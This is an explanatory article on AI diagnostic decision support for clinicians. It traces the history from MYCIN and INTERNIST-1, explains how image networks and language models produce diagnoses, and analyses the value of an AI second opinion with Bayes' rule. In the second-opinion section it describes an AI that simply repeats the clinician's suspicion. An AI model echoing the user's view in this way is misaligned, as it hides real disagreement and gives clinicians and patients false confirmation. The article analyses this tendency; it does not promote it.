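# AI second opinions and diagnostic decision support for clinicians

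## What diagnostic decision support is

A diagnostic decision-support tool is software that gives a clinician advice about a particular patient, such as what might be wrong or which test to order next, and leaves the decision to the clinician. The advice can be a number, an outline around a shadow on an X-ray, or a page of prose containing a differential diagnosis (the list of conditions that could explain a patient's findings, usually ranked by likelihood). Researchers have built such programs since the early 1970s, but for decades few clinicians used the ones that proposed diagnoses. Use has grown very fast since 2024, with tools built on large language models (LLMs), AI systems that are trained on large amounts of text and respond in writing to text and often to images.

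The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, defines support in much the same way. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) describes software meant to "enhance, inform and/or influence" a decision about care, rather than replace or direct the clinician's judgment. This definition depends on what the maker intends, but a clinician in a hurry can still treat a suggestion as an instruction. The same product may therefore work as advice in one clinic and as something closer to a decision in another.

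### Autonomous systems, reference works and scribes

Some medical software goes beyond supporting decisions and acts. The American Medical Association (AMA) maintains the codes US clinicians use for billing. Its *CPT Appendix S*, which a panel revised in May 2026, sorts AI software by how much of the work it does. Assistive software presents relevant data without interpreting them, augmentative software derives something new from the data, such as a risk score, and autonomous software interprets the data without a clinician's involvement.

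Some software labeled "autonomous" is still decision support in the sense used here. At Level I, the software recommends a diagnosis or treatment, which a clinician must accept or reject. Level II software moves from advising to acting, and goes ahead unless someone stops it in time. Level III software starts the treatment or test by itself and continues until a clinician intervenes.

A reference work, such as the electronic handbook UpToDate, contains general medical knowledge but no information about the individual patient. The distinction between reference works and decision support has become less clear, because the same LLM-based tool may serve as both. A clinician who asks it for the usual dose of a drug is looking something up, while one who describes a patient and asks for likely causes is getting decision support.

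AI scribes are tools that draft notes from the audio of a consultation. The Miami Herald treats scribes as the first wave of AI in medicine and bedside advice as a second wave that is just beginning. A scribe that added "consider a blood clot" to its draft would also be giving bedside advice.

### Four forms of tool

Clinicians meet decision support in four forms, which differ mainly in what sets them off.

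Image-reading software analyzes pictures from a scanner or camera. It may mark a suspected nodule, measure it, or name a likely disease. Programs that read electrocardiograms belong in this category too, since they also interpret a raw recording.

A risk score combines facts about a patient into an estimate of what may happen to them. One of the FDA's examples predicts future heart disease from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. Hospitals often set up an alert that goes out when a patient's score crosses a threshold.

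LLMs have made it common to get decision support by typing a question. The clinician describes the case in ordinary words and gets back a differential diagnosis, a suggested test or a summary of the evidence, and can then ask a follow-up question.

A background check runs automatically inside the patient record. Older checks apply fixed rules, for instance to warn that two drugs interact or that a colleague has already ordered the same test. Newer ones pass the clinician's draft note to an LLM, which looks for omissions and mistakes.

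### One patient, from complaint to diagnosis

A hypothetical 58-year-old man with high blood pressure comes to an emergency department with chest pain that began suddenly an hour ago and has moved to his back. He has an aortic dissection, but nobody knows this yet. The inner layer of his aorta, the body's main artery, has torn, and blood is forcing its way between the layers of the artery's wall.

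Within minutes a nurse records an electrocardiogram (ECG), the trace of the heart's electrical activity. The machine's software reads it and prints that it shows no sign of a heart attack. When the first blood results arrive, the record system calculates a risk score for heart attack and puts him in the middle band. An image-reading program then checks his chest X-ray and marks nothing on it. Even a correct reading can miss an aortic dissection, because the X-ray can look normal in 10–20% of patients who have one, as Strayer, Shearer and Hermann noted in *Screening, Evaluation, and Early Management of Acute Aortic Dissection in the ED* (2012).

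The physician still suspects his heart. This is an easy mistake to make because aortic dissection can imitate both acute coronary syndrome, the group of disorders that includes heart attacks, and a clot in the lungs, according to *D-dimer as a Rule-Out for Aortic Dissection*. She describes the case to an LLM-based tool, adds that the blood pressure in his two arms differs by 25 points, and asks what else would fit. Its reply lists dissection near the top.

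Suppose she never asks, and orders a blood thinner instead. A check running in the background could still catch the problem by comparing her order with the nurse's note about the pain and the unequal pressures. It would have to do so before he receives the drug, which can make the bleeding much worse. Either way, he needs a CT scan with contrast dye, which Strayer and colleagues describe as the most common imaging method for this diagnosis. Software may also read the scan and move it up the radiologist's queue. The radiologist confirms the tear and calls the surgeons.

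Real cases often lack the classic symptoms. Ferarrio and Burns (2026), in *Acute Thoracic Aortic Dissection*, reviewed 25 patients with dissections at an Australian emergency department and found that only five had the classic pain.

### Why a positive result for a rare disease is often false

Chest pain is a common complaint, but aortic dissection is a rare cause of it, as Alter, Eskin and Allegra stressed in *Diagnosis of Aortic Dissection in Emergency Department Patients is Rare* (2015). This mismatch matters for every form of diagnostic tool.

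Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom a tool flags. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag. If both are 90% and 10 of 1,000 patients have the disease, the tool would be expected to flag 9 of those 10 patients and 99 of the 990 without it.

| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool positive | 9 | 99 | 108 |
| Tool negative | 1 | 891 | 892 |
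| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The tool flags nine of the ten sick patients. It also flags a tenth of the 990 healthy ones, or 99 people. Only 9 of the 108 patients with a positive result are therefore sick, or about 8%. This figure is the positive predictive value. The negative predictive value, the share of negative results that are correct, is 891 out of 892, or 99.9%.

Predictive value depends on prevalence, meaning how common the disease is among the people tested:

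positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

If 200 of the 1,000 patients had the disease, the same tool would produce 180 true positives and 80 false positives, so 69% of its positive results would be correct. A tool that performs well in a specialist clinic, where many patients have the disease, can therefore produce mostly false alarms in general practice.

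Ferarrio and Burns found 8.6 dissections per 100,000 emergency visits. If a background check with the table's sensitivity and specificity screened every visit, it would catch seven or eight dissections per 100,000 visits and raise about 10,000 false alarms, or about 1,300 for each dissection caught. For half its alarms to be real, its specificity would have to exceed 99.99%. In practice, a clinician or a rule first narrows the group to patients with suspicious symptoms, which raises the prevalence and makes a positive result more likely to be correct.

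A tool with a low predictive value can still be useful. In the table, a positive result raises the chance of disease from 1% to 8%, and for a condition that kills an estimated 1–2% of untreated patients per hour, 8% may well justify a scan. Designers can also change the threshold at which a score counts as positive, but lowering it to catch more sick patients also flags more healthy ones. Overall accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is a poor guide here. The tool in the table gives the right answer for 900 of the 1,000 patients, while a program that always answered "no disease" would be right for 990.

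### From MYCIN to language models

MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues developed at Stanford University in the early 1970s, identified the bacteria causing severe infections and recommended antibiotics. It held about 600 if-then rules and could list the ones it had used to reach an answer. No hospital ever used it in routine care, although infectious disease specialists gave its prescriptions an acceptability rating of 65%, compared with 42.5–62.5% for those of five Stanford faculty members.

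INTERNIST-1, from the University of Pittsburgh, was designed to capture the knowledge of one eminent physician, Jack Myers, and by some accounts covered 70–80% of the diagnoses in internal medicine. A consultation took 30 to 90 minutes. DXplain, which Massachusetts General Hospital released in 1986, ranked possible diagnoses from the findings a user entered. Its main users were medical students.

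Poor accuracy seldom limited the use of these programs. Someone had to type in every finding, often on a separate machine, and *Computer-Based Diagnostic Expert Systems in Rheumatology* cites two research groups that considered data entry the most limiting factor. *Diagnostic accuracy of GPs when using an early-intervention decision support system* lists poor integration with the patient record, advice that came too late in the consultation, and physicians who saw little need for help as other obstacles.

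In the 2010s, neural networks trained on labelled examples learned to interpret X-rays, retinal photographs and skin images. Clinicians didn't have to type in findings because the images were already digital, but each network usually handled a narrow task. Like INTERNIST-1, LLMs can handle a broad range of diagnoses, but they accept a case as a clinician would write it down instead of requiring a questionnaire.

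### How many clinicians use these tools

The AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) covered 1,692 US physicians in January and February. The share who reported at least one use of AI was 72%, up from 48% in 2024. The headline figure of 81% also includes the 9% who were unsure which AI uses their practice offered. The most common use was summarising research and standards of care, at 39%, three times the 2024 figure. Only 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis, up from 12%. Among physicians who considered that use relevant to their practice, 45% already had it or expected to within the year. The answers are self-reported, and because they cover all kinds of AI, the share using LLMs is unclear.

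Usage records from OpenEvidence, an LLM-based service that answers clinicians' questions, come closer to that. In October 2026, *JAMA* published a study of about 950,000 US physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners who had used it. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that monthly active users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Clinical decisions, mostly about treatment and management, accounted for 51.9% of questions. Diagnosis accounted for 13.9%, which would be roughly 38 million of the approximately 271 million questions asked.

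The Nonalgorithmic blog essay *When the answer will be there* (2026) points out that the study counted questions without checking the answers, and that three of its authors work for OpenEvidence. Physicians within ten years of graduation used the service most relative to their share of the workforce. Clinicians also often asked about fields other than their own, where a wrong answer is harder to spot. Such questions made up 35% of the total in one specialty and as much as 88% in emergency medicine, which had the highest share.

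## How patient data become a suggested diagnosis

INTERNIST-1, an X-ray program and an LLM may all suggest a diagnosis for the same patient, but they start from different data. INTERNIST-1 added up points that physicians had assigned to typed findings. The X-ray program uses a neural network to calculate scores from pixels, and the LLM writes a list of diagnoses one word fragment at a time. Each method misses different things, largely because of the data it receives.

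### Scoring against a knowledge base

INTERNIST-1 compared each patient with a library of disease profiles, which are lists of the findings that can occur in a disease. Miller, Pople and Myers (1982), in *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, described more than 500 profiles, the product of 15 person-years of work. Three weights determined how much a finding counted:

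- Evoking strength (0 to 5) is how strongly the finding suggests the disease. At 1 the disease is a rare cause of the finding, and at 5 the finding occurs in no other disease.
- Frequency (1 to 5) is how often the disease produces the finding. At 3, about half of the patients with the disease have it.
- Import (1 to 5) is how much the finding needs explaining, whatever the patient turns out to have. Myers, in *The background of INTERNIST I and QMR*, gives a massively enlarged spleen a 5 and loss of appetite a 1.

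The medical literature rarely contained exact figures, so the team set the weights by judgment. The program then converted them into points on a steeply rising scale.

| Weight | Evoking strength (finding present and in the profile) | Frequency (finding in the profile but absent) | Import (finding present but not in the profile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | – | – |
| 1 | +4 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 | +10 | −4 | −6 |
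| 3 | +20 | −7 | −10 |
| 4 | +40 | −15 | −20 |
| 5 | +80 | −30 | −40 |

A disease's score was the sum of these points, plus a bonus if the disease had a known link to one the program had already diagnosed.

The 58-year-old man with the torn aorta is the example again, here with three findings and two candidate diseases. The weights are made up, but the points come from the real scale.

| Finding | Heart attack | Aortic dissection |
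|---|---|---|
| Sudden chest pain: present | +20 (evoking strength 3) | +4 (evoking strength 1) |
| Blood pressure differs between arms: present | −20 (not in profile, import 4) | +20 (evoking strength 3) |
| Heart attack pattern on ECG: absent | −15 (frequency 4) | 0 (not in profile) |
| Total | −15 | +24 |

Dissection leads by 39 points. INTERNIST-1 used only the lead over competing diagnoses, not the absolute score. Two diseases were competitors if together they explained no more of the patient's findings than one of them did alone. The two diseases here are competitors because dissection alone explains both the pain and the unequal pressures. The program settled on a diagnosis when that diagnosis had no competitor or led by at least 90 points, slightly more than the value of a finding unique to one disease. With a lead of 39, it would prompt the user with more questions, chosen to separate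 the two scores. After settling on a diagnosis, it set aside the findings that the disease explained and started again on the rest, so it could diagnose several diseases in one patient.

Now suppose nobody measures the pressure in the second arm. Heart attack then scores 5 and dissection 4, which reverses their order. INTERNIST-1 had some protection against such gaps because it tracked the profile findings it had no information about and chose its questions from them. It had much less protection against a wrong entry. If the user wrongly reports equal pressures, and unequal pressures have a frequency of 2 in dissection, dissection's score drops to 0 and nothing prompts the program to ask about the pressures again.

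Users could describe the patient only in a fixed vocabulary of about 3,550 findings, and Myers recalls that they had to type a term such as "ABDOMEN PAIN RIGHT UPPER QUADRANT" exactly. They could not enter anything that lacked a term, including details of the patient's appearance. The program also merged all findings into one list regardless of when they appeared, so pain that moved from the chest to the back would look the same as two separate pains unless someone had created a special term for it. Nor could the program reason about anatomy. In one test case it could not determine whether the liver or the pancreas was pressing on the stomach, and it diagnosed liver cancer in a patient with pancreatitis.

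Gaps in the disease profiles also caused errors. Myers notes that if the team had forgotten to list a finding, its presence counted against the correct disease. The program could never suggest a disease that had no profile. When Miller and colleagues tested it on 42 published hospital cases, they had to drop 23 because at least one major diagnosis was missing from the knowledge base. In the other 19, INTERNIST-1 identified 25 of 43 major diagnoses, while the hospital's clinicians identified 28. Its most common error was attributing a finding to the wrong disease. In one patient, it attributed low potassium to brain dysfunction from liver disease, but low potassium can help bring on that condition and needed a separate explanation.

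### From pixels to a flag

The emergency department of a teaching hospital in Mardin, Türkiye, routinely uses hChestXR, a commercial program that analyzes chest X-rays. The program scores each of eight findings from 1 to 100, including fractures, fluid around the lungs and pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall). If a score exceeds 50, it flags the finding and draws a box around the suspicious area. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* (Damar and Yaman, 2026) checked the program's output against CT scans of 920 patients.

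The maker, Hevi AI, does not disclose the network's design, but most image networks work broadly similarly. The X-ray enters as a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. The first layer slides small filters across this grid. Each filter multiplies a patch of neighboring pixels by a set of weights and adds up the results, which gives a high value wherever the patch contains a certain pattern, such as an edge. The next layer applies its own filters to those values, combining edges into curves, and later layers respond to larger patterns, such as the outline of a collapsed lung. The last layer combines everything into one score per condition.

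The network learns these filters in training, when an algorithm compares its scores with the correct labels for a large set of images and repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights to reduce the error. hChestXR's training set contained more than 300,000 chest X-rays, according to the user manual cited in *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* (Basar, Seker and colleagues, 2026). The program scores each finding separately, and several can be positive at once, whereas INTERNIST-1 weighed competing diagnoses against each other.

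One of Damar and Yaman's patients was a 25-year-old man who was short of breath. Within two minutes of his X-ray, hChestXR gave pneumothorax a score of 91. An emergency physician who later read the same image for the study, without seeing the AI's result, missed the pneumothorax, which a CT scan confirmed. In a 58-year-old man with a cough, the physician recognized atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, but the program's score was 50 or below and it flagged nothing.

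The researchers could not find out how far below 50 the scores were, because the hospital had no access to scores under the threshold. A clinician who sees no flag therefore cannot tell whether the score was 49 or 2. The same threshold also works very differently for different findings. With it, the AI caught 91% of pneumothoraces but only 58% of cases of pulmonary edema, or fluid in the lungs.

A threshold that suits one clinic can fail in another. For *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's mammography system at two London screening services without letting it affect care. They had chosen a threshold for each service using older data, mostly from 2016. In the first weeks, the system would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other for further tests, while the first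 human reader recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The team then raised the thresholds, which lowered the AI's recall rates to 6.7% and 10%. The problem was mainly the thresholds, because the network could still separate women with cancer from women without it about as well as before.

Newer equipment was probably part of the reason. In the team's earlier data, the system recalled 10.9% of women screened on a newer model of one manufacturer's machine and 6.3% of those screened on the older model. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* found a similar effect with another program. At a single threshold, that program flagged 5.0% of mammograms from Philips machines and 23.5% of those from Siemens machines. It missed 16 cancers that radiologists had caught at screening, 12 of them on Philips images. A hospital that replaces its scanner may have to reset the threshold, even if the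 software stays the same.

The choice of threshold matters more if no radiologist looks at the images below it. There is no settled method for choosing such a "rule-out" threshold, so Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) propose one in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*.

An image network receives very little besides the image. hChestXR analyzes a single frontal X-ray and doesn't use the patient's pain, pulse or blood tests. Google's system uses the four standard views from a screening visit. It recalled 7.1% of women attending for the first time, compared with 11.8% for the first reader. Among women who had attended before, it recalled more than the human readers did. A likely explanation is that radiologists can compare a returning woman's images with her earlier ones, while the system uses only the current ones.

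Some disease doesn't show on an X-ray, so neither a person nor a program can find it there, and a patient may have it even when the program flags nothing. When Basar and colleagues tested hChestXR at four hospitals in Türkiye and Bulgaria, they excluded abnormalities that showed up on CT but not on the X-ray, such as lung nodules smaller than 6 mm.

A network also cannot report a condition it has no score for. Aortic dissection sometimes widens the mediastinum, the central shadow between the lungs, but hChestXR's eight findings include neither dissection nor a widened mediastinum. Lunit INSIGHT CXR, a competing product described in *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis*, does score mediastinal widening. For the man with the torn aorta, an unmarked X-ray could mean that his mediastinum looks normal or that the hospital's program does not check it.

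### From text to a ranked list

An LLM first splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and converts each one into numbers. It uses these numbers to score every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. It produces a ranked list of diagnoses in the same way as any other text. Training on a great deal of medical writing has shaped its scores, but it has no separate table of diseases to search.

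PULSE, a research system for diagnosing hormone disorders, adds several steps around this process. Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, built it on a model with 32 billion parameters (adjustable weights), which they trained further on medical questions and diagnostic reasoning. They tested it on 82 difficult cases. The system works in five steps:

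1. The model writes eight ranked lists of possible diagnoses for the same case.
2. It merges different names for the same disease and keeps the ten best-supported candidates.
3. For each candidate, the system searches PubMed, a database of medical papers, and retrieves up to 20 abstracts.
4. The model summarizes whatever in the abstracts bears on this patient.
5. It receives the case, the ten candidates and the summary, and writes a final ranked list.

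In one example, a patient had a fast-growing swelling in the neck and high levels of thyroid antibodies. PULSE found papers linking Hashimoto's thyroiditis, an autoimmune disease of the thyroid, to lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system. Its final answer was lymphoma that had developed in a patient with Hashimoto's.

Adding outside documents in this way is called retrieval. It can supply facts that the model learned poorly or that appeared after its training, and it gives the clinician sources to check. However, PULSE searches by the names of its candidate diseases, so it retrieves papers about each of its ten candidates, however unlikely, and runs no search for any other disease. PULSE tended to favor rare or elaborate explanations. In some cases, it favored cancer when the patient's high blood calcium came from long immobility. Retrieval may not cause this tendency, but searching by disease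 name does little to correct it.

### What the prompt contributes and why runs differ

The prompt is all the text the model receives before it starts to write: the maker's standing instructions, the patient's data, any retrieved documents and the clinician's question. The prompt determines what the answer is about. The physician in the dissection case mentioned the unequal blood pressures and asked what else would fit. If she had asked only for the next blood test to rule out a heart attack, she might have received a correct answer that never mentioned the aorta.

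The layout of the answer seems to matter less than the choice of model. In *AI Consilium*, Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) had eight LLMs write second opinions on 190 published cases, once as free text and once in fixed sections with more detailed instructions. Another LLM graded the final reports from 0 to 3. The structured version changed a model's average score by at most 0.064 points, while the best and worst models were about half a point apart. Even after calibration, the grader's scores differed from physicians' by 0.78 points on average, so such a small gain could reflect the grader's preferences.

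The same prompt can also produce different answers, because the model usually picks the next token partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how much chance is involved. If token *i* has the score *zᵢ* and the temperature is *T*, its probability is

*pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ* / *T*) ÷ Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ* / *T*)

If "infarction" and "dissection" are the only possible next words and "infarction" scores one point higher, the model writes "infarction" 73% of the time at a temperature of 1. At 0.1, it writes "infarction" more than 99.99% of the time. These percentages are the chances that the model will write the word, not that the patient has the disease. An early word choice can also affect the rest of the answer, since the model generates each new word based on what it has already written.

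PULSE uses this randomness to bring in a wide range of diagnoses, writing the eight lists at a temperature of 1.0. It writes the final list at 0.1 to make the answer more stable. Answers can still differ at a low temperature, because tiny rounding differences between computers can change a close choice, and the vendor may replace the model. A stable answer can also be wrong, since a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

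On longer tasks, results can vary widely between runs. *PhysicianBench* (2026) tested 12 LLM agents, which carry out a series of actions by themselves, on 100 tasks from real consultations in an electronic record system. The best agents in May 2026 completed 46% of the tasks but solved only 28% reliably over repeated attempts. A clinician who gets one good result from such a tool has therefore learned little about how the next attempt will go.

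### Several models or roles working together

Some systems imitate a case conference. In Bokov and colleagues' system, a model picks up to five specialist roles for a case, such as neurologist and radiologist, and writes an opinion in each role without access to the other opinions. It merges the opinions into one report, and each role then votes to accept the report or objects and proposes a change. The model, now acting as moderator, checks the objections against the case and revises the report. Voting and revision continue for up to five rounds, and then the model writes a final version.

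The conference reports scored higher than the lead role's first opinion on all five criteria that the researchers applied to both. But the conference also gave the model many more chances to revise its work, and a single role might have improved as much with the same number of attempts. In the main test one model played all the roles, so the "neurologist" and the "radiologist" had the same training and gaps in knowledge, and their agreement is weak evidence that a report is correct. All roles eventually accepted the report in 97.8% of runs. One model's roles had unanimously rejected every first draft, but they still reached agreement in nearly all runs.

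An average case used about 107,000 tokens with free text and 133,000 with fixed sections, mostly because the model processed the case and earlier opinions again at each step. Bokov and colleagues also cite a large benchmark by Liu and colleagues, in which agent systems were only moderately more accurate than single LLMs but used more than ten times as many tokens and took more than twice as long.

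How much a multi-agent design helps depends on the underlying model. *ClinicalAgents* (2026) tested one such design with four LLMs. All four improved, and the weakest had the largest relative gain. *Agentic systems for breast cancer treatment recommendations* (2026) found that added agents helped in some combinations of model and task but not in others, and recommends testing each combination. As single models improve, adding agents may help less.

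Combining different kinds of model makes more obvious sense, since each can handle data that the other handles badly. One example is AICare, which hospitals in China use in kidney care and obstetrics. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) describes AICare's network, which estimates a patient's risk from test results taken at irregular intervals over many visits. An LLM then turns the main findings into a written recommendation. The first network tracks the order and timing of events, which INTERNIST-1 mostly lost.

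### What the text leaves out

PULSE accepts only text. It can use a written description of a scan but not the scan itself, and it has no information about whether a patient looks gray or winces when he turns over unless someone writes it down. The test cases came with detailed histories, examinations and laboratory results, so a clinician had already noticed and recorded the relevant findings. A question typed in a hurry in an emergency department will often contain much less.

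If a finding is missing from the text, the model cannot determine whether the patient doesn't have it or nobody checked. Without the second blood pressure reading in the description, an LLM might reasonably rank a heart attack first for the man with the torn aorta. Developers can set up an LLM to prompt the clinician for missing information, but PULSE's five steps don't include this.

Errors in the record are harder to catch. Suppose the nurse measures the same arm twice by mistake and records equal pressures for both arms. In a system like PULSE, that entry goes into all eight lists and influences which diseases make the top ten. The system then retrieves papers about those diseases, and the model summarizes them with the false entry still in its input. The answer can be wrong for this patient even if every citation is genuine and every quotation is accurate.

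Adding more roles would not help much, because they all work from the same description. The moderator in Bokov and colleagues' system can remove a symptom that the model made up, because the symptom does not appear in the case, but the moderator has nothing to check the false blood pressure against. A contradiction elsewhere in the record might raise doubts, but otherwise somebody has to measure the blood pressure in both arms again.

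## What makes an AI's answer a second opinion

A second opinion is an assessment of a case by someone or something other than the first assessor. Its main purpose is to catch mistakes in the first assessment, so it is most useful when the first opinion did not influence it. An AI's answer can easily lack this independence, because clinicians often mention what they suspect when they ask the AI, and it may simply repeat their suspicion.

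### What human second opinions change

Second opinions from human doctors change the treatment more often than the diagnosis. *Patient-driven second opinions in oncology* (Jahanzeb, 2026) reviews 60 publications, including one on a US program that gave second opinions to 6,791 patients across all specialties. These changed the diagnosis in 14.8% of cases and the treatment in 37.4%. In an earlier review of cancer care that Jahanzeb cites, the share of cases with a change in diagnosis, treatment or prognosis ranged from 12% to 69% across studies.

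Part of the variation comes from what researchers count and which patients they study. Mayo Clinic reported in 2017 that as many as 88% of its second-opinion patients left with a "new or refined" diagnosis. *Outcomes of second opinions in general internal medicine* (Burger, Westerink and Vrijsen, 2020) counted only new diagnoses and found that 13% of 173 patients at a Dutch hospital received one. Most of these patients had arrived with no diagnosis, often with fatigue or abdominal pain. Doctors started or changed a treatment in 56% of them, but only 19% of all patients received one that is known to have helped.

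Doctors giving second opinions also order tests. In the Dutch study, 89% of the standard blood tests repeated earlier ones, as did roughly a quarter to a third of the scans, endoscopies and tissue examinations. Some of this repetition is probably wasteful, but it can reveal a wrong result in the record. An LLM that works only from the first doctor's notes can't catch errors this way.

A second opinion that differs from the first isn't always better. In a survey that Jahanzeb describes, urologists recommended surgery for prostate cancer in 71% of first opinions and 91% of second opinions, including for low-risk disease. We can't tell from these figures which group of patients got the better advice. As Bokov and colleagues note, it is sometimes impossible to establish which of two opinions was more accurate. It is easier when later evidence shows which was right. In a US study of breast imaging,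 the first reading had missed 35% of the cancers that doctors diagnosed after a second reading.

Agreement between two doctors doesn't prove that either is right, since both may have made the same mistake. They may also disagree more than they admit. In interviews with 26 Dutch cancer and blood specialists, doctors who gave second opinions described keeping quiet about minor disagreements to protect their relationship with the referring doctor.

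### What else a good second opinion needs

A second opinion can name the right disease and still be poor advice, for example if it recommends a drug the patient can't safely take. Bokov and colleagues' benchmark, AI Consilium, therefore grades eight qualities from 0 to 3. The table gives the average scores of the eight LLMs' final reports, in free text and in fixed sections.

| Quality | What the grader looks for | Free text | Fixed sections |
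|---|---|---|---|
| Factual grounding | Claims match the case, with no invented findings | 2.35 | 2.39 |
| Priorities | The most important problems come first | 2.77 | 2.83 |
| Use of data | The report uses all information that affects the decision | 2.69 | 2.64 |
| Reasoning | Conclusions follow from the facts | 2.82 | 2.82 |
| Differential diagnosis | Relevant diseases, with evidence for and against each | 2.81 | 2.77 |
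| Final conclusion | Clear, correct and suitably certain | 1.42 | 1.38 |
| Management | Specific, justified and well-timed next steps | 2.44 | 2.74 |
| Safety | Urgent risks, drug interactions and follow-up | 2.24 | 2.13 |

The models wrote good lists of possible diseases and coherent arguments but were much weaker at committing to a conclusion. The size of this weakness is uncertain because the LLM that graded the reports was also least reliable on that item. Its scores for conclusions differed from physicians' by an average of 1.67 points on a three-point scale. For safety, the second-weakest item, the difference was 1.07 points.

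The benchmark gives a report 0 for factual grounding if it contains a made-up finding that matters clinically, and if the conclusion rests on that finding, the conclusion can score no more than 1. More discussion between the simulated specialists did not produce better reports. Reports finished after one round of voting averaged 2.53 and those that took two rounds averaged 2.42, although the cases were about equally complex.

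The list does not include independence. Bokov and colleagues did not show the models a first doctor's opinion, so they could not test whether seeing one would have influenced the models' answers.

### How much a second positive opinion adds

Bayes' rule gives the value of independence in numbers. It specifies how far new evidence should change a probability, and it is simplest to apply with odds:

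odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of a positive opinion is sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity). Suppose a disease has 10% prevalence, and a doctor and an AI each have 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The odds of disease start at 1 to 9. A positive opinion from the doctor has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 ÷ 0.1 = 8, which raises the odds to 8 to 9, or a probability of 47%.

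Now the AI gives a positive opinion too. If its opinion is independent of the doctor's, the odds multiply by 8 again, to 64 to 9, a probability of 88%. Independent here means that the AI catches 80% of sick patients whether or not the doctor caught them, and wrongly flags 10% of healthy patients whether or not the doctor did.

If the AI instead copies the doctor's answer in a random share *c* of cases, the likelihood ratio of its agreement shrinks to

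[*c* + (1 − *c*) × sensitivity] ÷ [*c* + (1 − *c*) × (1 − specificity)]

With copying in half of all cases, the ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.55, or about 1.6. With constant copying it is 1, so the second opinion adds nothing. The table applies the same numbers to 1,000 patients, 100 of whom are sick.

| Positive opinions | Sick patients | Healthy patients | Chance of disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 80 | 90 | 47% |
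| Doctor and independent AI | 64 | 9 | 88% |
| Doctor and AI that copies half the time | 72 | 49.5 | 59% |
| Doctor and AI that always copies | 80 | 90 | 47% |

Copying makes an AI disagree less often, but its disagreement is still equally strong evidence. If the doctor's opinion is positive and the independent AI's is negative, the chance of disease falls to 16%. The result is the same with an AI that copies half the time, because it can disagree only when it isn't copying. That AI disagrees with about 49 of the doctor's 170 positive opinions, compared with 97 for the independent AI. A clinician who knows that an AI tends to copy should therefore give less weight to its agreement but take its disagreement as seriously as before.

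### Shared errors without copying

Two assessors can make the same mistakes without any contact. Suppose that 50 of the 900 healthy patients have a harmless condition that both the doctor and the AI always mistake for the disease. Each still has a specificity of 90%, and their errors on all other patients are independent. When both opinions are positive, the chance of disease is now 55% instead of 88%, which is slightly worse than with an AI that copies the doctor half the time.

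The case description is one source of shared errors. A false entry, such as the equal blood pressures the nurse recorded, misleads both the physician and the AI.

An AI's training also affects whether its answer is a second opinion. Many medical AI systems learn from labels that doctors supplied, as *Doubting AI Predictions* (De-Arteaga, Chouldechova and Dubrawski, 2022) points out for radiology. If those doctors tended to overlook a certain pattern, the AI probably learned to overlook it too. Such training also merges different views into a single answer that doesn't show the disagreement. In the paper's data, six physicians independently judged the quality of images from 98 examinations of the cervix, and they disagreed on 66% of them.

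De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using such disagreement. Their method estimates which physician is most likely to contradict the AI on a given case, so that the clinician can ask that person. In 72% of the cases where the six physicians had disagreed, it picked one who contradicted the AI. That physician may be wrong, and the researchers did not test whether the method leads to better decisions.

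### AI-first and AI-second

A clinician can see an AI's answer before giving their own (AI-first) or only afterwards (AI-second). *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders with 70 US physicians, nearly all of them in internal medicine. The trial ran from December 2024 to January 2025.

Each physician had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. The AI was a version of GPT-4 with special instructions but no extra training. The 27 physicians in the AI-first group pasted in the case, read the AI's five diagnoses and seven next steps, and then wrote their answers. The 43 in the AI-second group first answered without the AI, using conventional resources such as UpToDate or Google. They then pasted the case and their answers into the AI together. The AI replied with its own analysis and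 a table comparing it with theirs, and the physicians revised or kept their answers.

Physicians who didn't know the source of an answer graded it on a 19-point scale. The scale covered three possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps.

| Who answered | Answers graded | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 146 | 75% |
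| Physicians, AI-second | 146 | 82% |
| Physicians, AI-first | 108 | 85% |
| AI alone | 30 | 87% |

The paper's summary reports a score of 90% for the AI alone, while its results section reports 87%. Both figures describe the same 30 answers, but 87% is the average and 90% is the median, rounded up from 89.5%. The average is the fairer comparison because the physicians' scores are also averages. Even the average involves a guess, since the AI did not rank its seven next steps and the researchers graded the first three.

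The trial had no separate group that worked without AI. The 75% comes from the AI-second physicians' first answers, before they saw the AI's analysis. By the time they reached 82%, they had seen that analysis and also taken a second look at each case. The second look alone might have improved some of their answers, and the trial can't separate the two effects.

The AI-first score avoids this problem because it comes from different physicians, whom the researchers assigned at random. But the physicians in the group that scored 75% knew they could revise their answers later, and may have put less effort into the first version. A large effect seems unlikely, because physicians with conventional resources had a median score of 74% on the same cases in a 2024 trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues.

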